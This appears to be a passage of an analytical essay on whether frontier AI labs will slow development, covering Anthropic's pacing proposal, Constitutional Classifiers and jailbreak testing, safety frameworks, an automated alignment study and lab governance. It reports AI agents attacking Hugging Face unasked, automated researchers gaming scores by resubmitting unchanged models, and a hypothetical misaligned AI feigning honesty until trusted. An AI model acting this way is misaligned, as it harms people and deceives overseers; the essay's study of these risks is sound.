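Amodei tested Karnofsky's prediction in a September essay, where he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He called the remedy "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter the essay links to.

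He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one of them without waiting for anyone else. It promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside staff. Companies in an assurance game lack this kind of checking, and one that wants to slow down needs it to know whether the others have slowed too.

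The other steps depend on other companies and on governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for good reasons.

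Altman agreed about pacing the frontier and said OpenAI would take in evaluators on the same terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Holding them back would reduce misuse, but it would do much less about AI that speeds up AI research, since that happens inside the companies. Neither reply endorsed the whole plan, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

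Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Zuckerberg did not, and ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he implied the industry had no need to slow down together and cited Meta's own delay of a model as an example.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That reading is hostile, but it has some basis. Anthropic's policy writing maintains that democracies must lead in AI, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei combines his call for pacing with support for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. An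 American company may want everyone to slow down only if America stays ahead. If China sets the opposite condition, no agreement can satisfy both, even if each side sincerely fears the technology.

### What followed

The US government later took some smaller steps. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says that a voluntary accord between the White House and the industry recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. Neither step limits the pace of development.

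Anthropic did not visibly slow down in the weeks after the essay either. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. In either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, a company that did not trust its rivals would speed up while asking everyone to slow down, and so would a company that never meant to slow down.

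On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says this period may grow. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei concedes that these will make up for part of the lost time.

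Anthropic and its American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its lead by delaying six weeks. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial". But he wrote in September that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, so the delay is short relative to the risk.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI says that halting training of its best models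 in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It describes something close to an assurance game when it complains that, without shared standards, a company that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same.

The proposal is weakest at giving companies confidence that the others are complying, which an assurance game requires. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and has promised to publish its own figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculates the figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also includes no designated verifier and no penalty for breaking the agreement.

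Amodei now wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. He says only legislation would ensure widespread compliance. Freedom Bunker quotes an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, that rules aimed only at frontier companies, which have many lawyers, would let those companies write the rules and shut newcomers out. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar considers slowing down insufficient, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

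Google has given little sign of slowing down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases cannot be a response to Anthropic's delay, which became public only afterwards, and Google must have trained at least some of the models before September. Still, Hassabis's support for pacing did not keep Google from releasing them.

### Which game do the offers suggest?

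Apart from the evaluators and some short delays, nearly everything companies are offering in 2026 depends on others taking part. Companies would behave this way in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both they gain from a deal that binds everyone. Even a company set on racing can praise slowing down when the praise doesn't constrain it, but it should resist inspections and penalties. A company's attitude to enforcement is therefore better evidence of its intentions than its attitude to slowing down.

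By that standard, the embedded evaluators are the best evidence so far that Anthropic and OpenAI would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. That evidence has weakened since September. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the original pledges excellent but finds that neither company is providing the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. That reason is plausible, but a company that intended to cheat could also use it as an excuse.

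Anthropic imposes a 14-day waiting period on itself and wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. The difference shows roughly how much longer Amodei says he would wait if his rivals had to wait too. Anthropic gives up little by asking for a law that Congress may never pass, so the test will be whether it still supports the longer wait if a bill comes close to passing.

The short delays don't fit any of the tables. Slowing alone is the worst outcome in all three games, yet Anthropic chose to do it, and OpenAI did it after its own systems caused trouble. Losing a few weeks evidently hurts a company less than the tables imply, or has benefits that make up for the harm, such as better protection against theft. The games fit a slowdown of many months better, and no frontier company has offered to slow down that long alone.

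Karnofsky's account therefore needs correcting, but much of it still holds. He was too pessimistic about what leaders would say, and probably about what OpenAI would accept. His doubts about Musk look reasonable, since Musk has said that research will not slow, and Zuckerberg has behaved as Karnofsky expected. His forecast that a withdrawal would slow progress only slightly also remains plausible, because Altman and the others offered to slow down alongside Anthropic, but none of them offered to slow down if Anthropic left. A company that closed its frontier research for good would have nothing left to offer in exchange for the others slowing down. But a complete stop by a leading company might shock governments into acting. No company has tried this, so Karnofsky has no direct evidence that it would fail.

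The answer also depends on whether slowing down means a slower pace or a full halt. Amodei favours a slower pace but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties, including China. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states but leave Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. If those reasons are enough for him to refuse, Anthropic is itself one of the companies set on racing, at least on the question of a full halt.

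## What can a frontier company do for safety that outsiders cannot?

If rivals would keep racing whatever a careful company did, that company's best reason to stay at the frontier is what it can do for safety there. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that it can help in three ways: by developing inexpensive protections that competitors adopt, by encouraging a race to the top driven partly by competition for recruits, and by telling the world what its models do, which can help even if no competitor changes. He thinks a company can do all of this much better if it has the most powerful or most popular models.

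A few years ago he wasn't sure that any company could do this and still compete. He now believes Anthropic does both, though he says it may not last. He attributes this partly to the many top employees who joined because they want to take on the safety tax, so safety work attracts some of the talent that offsets it.

### Cheap protections that rivals might adopt

A protection developed at one company lowers the risk from other companies' models only if it works, costs little and reaches the companies whose models are dangerous. Karnofsky compares developing such a protection to developing solar power, which needed a lot of research before it could compete with coal. He offers RLHF as an example for anyone who thinks it was a good thing, but the example is disputed because RLHF also has commercial value. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a better test, because they are meant to stop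 people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that bypass its training. Universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, are the most worrying because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions.

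*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many sample questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate them, reword them and add known jailbreak techniques, then use the results to train two more models as classifiers. One checks the user's question. The other scores the answer as the main model writes it, and stops it if the harm score passes a threshold. When a new danger appears, the company can rewrite the constitution and generate new examples.

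To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, but this version refused far more requests than later ones. The researchers then built a more practical version, which these participants did not attack, and tested it automatically on questions about chemical weapons. It refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, against 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. Adding the classifiers increased the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run it by 23.7 per cent.

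Using nearly a quarter more computing power for safety is a heavy burden for a company that sells access to its models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs much less. A check that takes very little computing monitors the main model's internal activity as it writes, and sends about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a classifier that takes more. The system needs 3.5 per cent of the extra computing that the previous generation needed. If that generation needed about as much as the 2025 version, the safeguard now adds less than 1 per cent to the computing used to run the model. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Testers attacked it for about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

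All of these figures come from Anthropic's own staff, and failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Testers had found four universal jailbreaks in the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Nobody in the bounty programme found one in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. The classifiers also do little about a model with harmful aims of its own. They protect only models that a company runs on its own servers, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

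It is harder to establish whether other companies took up the method. Anthropic (2026) says that some companies have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons, but it doesn't name them. OpenAI uses a fast filter to detect conversations about biology, followed by a more thorough check. That resembles Anthropic's newer design, but OpenAI described it first. Either company may have learned from the other, or both may have separately found a fairly obvious way to save money. No company wants to be known for helping a terrorist, so competitors had their own reasons to build such filters.

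### How safety frameworks spread

A race to the top works only if companies gain something by being more responsible than their competitors and outsiders can tell a serious policy from a cosmetic one. Anthropic expressed hope for such a race when it published its safety framework in September 2023. The framework required the company to pause training if its protections fell behind its models. If every frontier company adopted such a rule, they would have to solve the safety problems first to get ahead.

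In its announcement, Anthropic credits ARC Evals, the outside group that became METR, with originating this approach. The company also notes in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the British government was advocating such policies.

After OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic, governments became more involved. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's comparison of existing policies that August covered three. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve, including Meta's and a draft from xAI. xAI had replaced the draft with a full version by December.

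Anthropic's example may well have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since both acted early. It is a weaker explanation for Meta and xAI, which followed only after the promise in Seoul. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, still listed six signatories of that promise without a framework, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu.

Since then, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks by law. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic says its policy helped inform the laws. If so, Anthropic may have achieved more by giving legislators something to copy than by pressuring rivals. Karnofsky also wants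 companies to test policies that regulators could later impose on everyone.

The contents of the frameworks are less impressive than their number. In its December comparison, METR found that eight of the twelve, including Meta's but not xAI's, set conditions for halting a model's development. There are some signs of companies outdoing each other. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, covered manipulation and misalignment, which were not among the main threats in Anthropic's policy at the time. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded all twelve, found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. If companies were racing to the top, they would be copying those practices,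 and the gap would be much smaller.

Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. When Anthropic loosened its safety framework in 2026, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

In July 2025 Karnofsky praised OpenAI for publishing a model spec, a document describing how its models should behave, and hoped that most companies would do the same. A year later the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for publishing one. OpenAI's example may not have led Anthropic to do so, but the episode suggests that good practices can also start at companies that safety advocates trust less than Anthropic.

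### Telling the world what the models can do

A company can test a model before release and without its safeguards, which outsiders usually cannot. METR cites OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Someone testing only the public product would have had trouble telling whether the model was unable to help or the safeguards were blocking it.

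Such findings reduce risk only if the company publishes them even when they are embarrassing, and only if they are clear enough to make somebody act. Anthropic had planned that when one of its models reached a dangerous level of ability, it would strengthen its own protections and use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to do the same. In February 2026 it admitted that its hope of building agreement about the risks this way "did not play out in practice", although it saw some effect.

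Having the strongest models has not given Anthropic a reliable way to measure their biological risk. Its models now pass most of the company's quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing a test of knowledge doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company strengthened its protections as a precaution, but it had only a weak case for asking others to do the same. It also complains that governments have turned towards competitiveness and growth.

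Karnofsky is more encouraged by alignment research. He says experiments at Anthropic and elsewhere have shown models doing "really sketchy stuff" in fairly realistic settings, and people are taking notice. He also points to Clio, a system that lets Anthropic study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Only a company with a popular product can collect that kind of information.

Yet he also describes a case where this evidence would be missing when it was most needed. A misaligned AI might do best by being helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Researchers might find hints of deception inside the model, but they would struggle to convince anyone if the model never behaved badly.

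### Putting AI to work on alignment

A frontier company can also use its newest models for safety research before anyone else has them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies how well current models do this work. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen took part in its fellowship programme, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley.

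They chose ten alignment failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose). For each failure, five AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each read the literature and proposed a training method. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the AI researcher trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The AI researchers saw each other's results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

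The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that the method closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model improved from 60 to 80 out of 100, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. This multiplies the shares together and takes a root, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one test from the AI researchers. On that hidden test, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

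For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training itself, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

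Chen and colleagues warn that this was not a direct contest. Each person submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, whereas the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Researchers at frontier companies might also have done better than the participants. The study therefore shows that AI can search through many methods cheaply, but not that it has better research judgement than people.

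In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result may exaggerate how close the early version came to the released model in safety.

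The AI systems acting as researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reports as its best. Chen and colleagues caution that their systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

They also note that the tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. New or rare failures may have no test. Others may appear only when a model works by itself for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

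*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that, on questions no test can settle, automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI sabotages the work. A company would then be confident in a system that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues accept this concern, and chose to work on measurable failures partly because of it. Their success is encouraging for known problems, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can solve problems where people cannot check the answer.

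### What outsiders can do

Most of that study did not need a frontier company's permission. Anyone can download the small models that the AI researchers trained, and Chen and colleagues published their code. A university could repeat the main experiments as an ordinary paying customer of Claude. Only the work on the early version of Opus 4.8 required something only Anthropic could provide. Outsiders still need somebody to build and sell a model as capable as Claude, but the seller doesn't have to be especially careful.

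Some important outside work depends even less on the companies. METR didn't need access to a secret model to come up with its idea for safety frameworks. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed AI control, which tests whether monitoring would catch a model that was trying to do harm. Researchers can study this with a simulated misaligned model, and Chen and colleagues suggest using such tests to make automated researchers safer. Universities can also write the tests that companies use. Dan Hendrycks and others, mostly at Berkeley, created one of the three tests that Chen and colleagues used to check general ability.

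Outsiders depend much more on the companies when they want to study an unreleased model, remove its safeguards or see how a company works internally. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which required Anthropic's cooperation. METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, can buy access to a released model but need the company's permission to examine one before release. The company can refuse permission next time, so evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Even the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI do not yet have full access.

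Outsiders have the advantage of independence. Karnofsky says neutrality is much of what a nonprofit has to offer, and that his marriage would have prevented him from offering it. He thinks companies have a different advantage with politicians, who want to know how a rule would affect business. But someone without a stake in the answer has to check a company's claim that its own product is safe.

### How much has each route achieved?

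The classifiers are the best evidence that a frontier company can make its models safer without giving up much commercially. Outsiders could have invented the method, but they could not have built it into a closed model or measured how often it interrupted real customers. The method has probably made Anthropic's own models harder to misuse. There is little evidence that it made other companies' models safer, and a company less concerned about catastrophe could have done the same engineering.

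Frameworks have spread much further, but competition is only part of the reason. An outside group supplied the idea, Anthropic showed that a company could adopt it, and governments got many hesitant companies to follow. By going first, Anthropic probably saved some time and gave legislators a working example. But the resulting frameworks are not yet strict enough to show that rivals were competing to be safe.

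The clearest advantage frontier companies have is that they can tell the public about the newest models, which only they can see before release. So far, their warnings have led to less action by rivals and governments than Anthropic hoped. Part of this advantage exists only because companies decide who gets access to the models. A law that gave independent evaluators the same access would let them find and publish much of the evidence about these models.

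## Do good intentions survive money and competition?

A careful company can lower the risk only while it stays careful. Many critics accept that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic meant what they said about the dangers, but still expect both companies to drift towards ordinary commercial behaviour. This can happen without anyone lying, through many small decisions that each look reasonable to the people making them.

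### How a careful company drifts

Training the best models costs far more than donors are likely to give, so a frontier company has to raise money from investors and sign long contracts for computing power, which make stopping expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It must pay $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to pause for some months. To pause for several years, it would probably need its suppliers to release it from its contracts.

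In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Having sold shares on that basis, Anthropic would find it awkward to tell shareholders that the plan had become too dangerous.

Some of Anthropic's investors profit from scaling twice, as shareholders and as suppliers. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing power, together bought $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing, each own a stake worth more than $100 billion. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has a class of shares for such partners that generally carries no votes. But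 a supplier can still exert pressure through the terms of the next contract.

Employees have money at stake too. Non-founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their Anthropic shares on the first day of trading, and most must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Until then, a delay that lowers the share price makes them poorer. The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with about $4 billion each at the offer price. The pledge weakens their selfish motive for growth. But a founder who plans to give $16 billion to good causes also has an unselfish reason to want a high share price, and may find it easier to act on.

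Hiring and departures narrow the range of opinion inside a company. People who think frontier companies are harmful rarely apply to them, and employees who come to think so tend to leave. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of a company's 1,000 employees doubt its strategy. Each year 30 per cent of the doubters and 10 per cent of the others leave, and only 5 per cent of their replacements are doubters. After three years doubters make up about 12 per cent of the staff, although nobody has changed their mind. A chief executive who asks employees whether the strategy is sound will hear more agreement than before and may mistake it for evidence that the strategy is sound.

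### An argument for every kind of progress

*What just happened?* argues that when people inside these companies reason about their own effect on the world, their reasoning also tends to favour staying in the race. Its author joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. The essay calls producing the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization", and claims that alignment researchers did this by advancing AI at all three leading companies.

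Researchers can usually imagine a future in which the work they want to do helps, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. One popular argument was that going slowly would only build up a hardware overhang. People made the same argument about algorithms, investment and public awareness. In each case they assumed that something else would limit the pace of AI, so speeding up their own part would do little harm. But if people use this argument to speed up every part, nothing is left to limit the pace.

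Altman also used the overhang argument, saying that faster progress in algorithms would make a sudden jump less likely. The essay's author believed him until hearing that he planned to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of hardware, the supposed source of the danger.

The argument that "someone else would do it anyway" is weaker when the someone else is using the same argument. Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and then moved to DeepMind, which had paid little attention to language models. He told his new colleagues that they needed to catch up, and in 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model. OpenAI's researchers could say that a rival would build such models if they didn't, but one of their former colleagues had helped turn DeepMind into that rival. Other teams at Google were already working on language models, so Irving's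 move probably changed the timing more than the outcome.

The essay makes a similar charge against Dario Amodei. While at OpenAI, he led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. He then founded Anthropic, whose strategy depends on a race he had helped speed up. He still defends that strategy.

Much of this evidence is one person's memory, and the author often says so. The author argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power, and compares them to a fund manager who agrees that the market is in a bubble but promises to sell before the crash. The author does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

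Karnofsky's claim that rivals would race regardless is very convenient for Anthropic, but it could still be true, and much of it has held up through the events of 2026. The essay recommends that people name the beliefs on which a decision depends and admit it when events disprove them. Karnofsky's claim can at least be tested this way, because rivals could disprove it by slowing down. If a company would argue for racing whatever its competitors did, it is no longer treating their behaviour as a reason.

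### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders tried to protect its mission through its ownership structure. They set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019, when it needed more money, it created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' profits. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its main duty to humanity. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

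The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

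The evidence is mixed for the common view that commercial interests overrode safety in this case. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Employees may also have objected because the decision was abrupt and unexplained. Still, although the directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, they could not sustain the decision once the staff and the main investor opposed it. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* the following May that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

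That same month, *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign, even though he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to earned shares. OpenAI dropped the terms, released former staff from them and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. For years, outsiders had been unable to tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

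Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed sides, resigned in May, as did Jan Leike. They had led the team preparing to align superintelligence, and OpenAI had promised that team a fifth of its computing power. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team. In October, when Miles Brundage left, it also disbanded the group he led, which advised on readiness for AGI. Some executives with no special role in safety left that autumn too, so not every resignation was about risk.

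Investors, meanwhile, wanted OpenAI to have a more conventional corporate structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In December OpenAI proposed to take control away from the nonprofit, which would have kept shares and run charitable programmes. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control.

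The new structure took effect in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits, and the caps on profits ended. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Under the agreement with the attorneys general, it appoints every director of the business and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety. These are strong formal powers, but nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the agreement took effect, so the job of checking the company fell mostly to its own directors.

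The agreement could also change. In June, a commentator told Fortune (2026) that it would be no surprise for OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to amend the agreement if the structure made it hard for the company to go public at a reasonable price. That month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. By September, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) linked the wait to safety fears. As of December 2026, OpenAI is still private and expects to list in the first half of 2027. It has cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). A company short of willing investors is more likely to give them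 what they want, so the next year will test whether the agreement stays as it is.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. That form permits directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to, and Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue if directors neglect the public purpose. The company therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share and uses it to elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic says the trustees own none of its equity and are independent of its managers and investors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

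The trust gained its powers in stages. Kingston, a business ethics professor, gives a qualified yes to the question of whether it really elects a majority of the board. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) records that by early October one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. The trust had then chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust could restore its majority at any time by filling the seat.

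The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can elect directors who would. Whether it would do so for safety reasons depends largely on who the trustees are. In late October they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. The directors they oversee include the co-founder of Netflix and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. These people know how to run large institutions, but none of them made a career in alignment. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

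It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter did not let shareholders overrule it without its consent. But a separate agreement, which Anthropic has not published, governs the trust itself, and Fortune called the power of a supermajority of investors to end the arrangement a kill switch. According to Mowshowitz, the new prospectus lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold shares that carry votes on certain limited matters but no right to profits.

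The listing also gave the founders control through a single share, held by a company the seven of them own. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Dario Amodei owns only about 2 per cent of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so without this share outside investors could easily have outvoted him. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and if most of them cannot agree, it follows the votes of public shareholders. It lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

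Anthropic's structure therefore protects its founders well against impatient investors but gives the public much less protection against the founders. If the trust tried to slow the company against the wishes of its founders and staff, they could overrule it or threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did. The trust is most likely to matter if the founders are divided or after most of them have left.

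Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company's initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, and the company has warned them that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that investors might pay less because of the company's duty to that mission. Yet the shares sold above the planned price range and opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price. Investors may accept the mission, but they may also doubt that it will cost them much.

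The larger effect of the listing is that everyone at Anthropic can now see each day how investors judge its decisions. A falling share price makes it harder to recruit and raise money, even when shareholders have no effective vote. But employees who can sell their shares can also afford to resign. Anthropic still announced a six-week training delay eleven days after listing, but as a public company it has not yet had to choose between safety and avoiding a large, lasting loss of revenue.

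### Companies where one owner decides

DeepMind's founders also sought protection for their mission. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board, but it never named the members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. Google DeepMind is now a division of Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes. Alphabet can pay for AI from its advertising profits, so DeepMind has less need than Anthropic or OpenAI to please outside investors. But Alphabet would prevail if Hassabis wanted a long pause and it did not.

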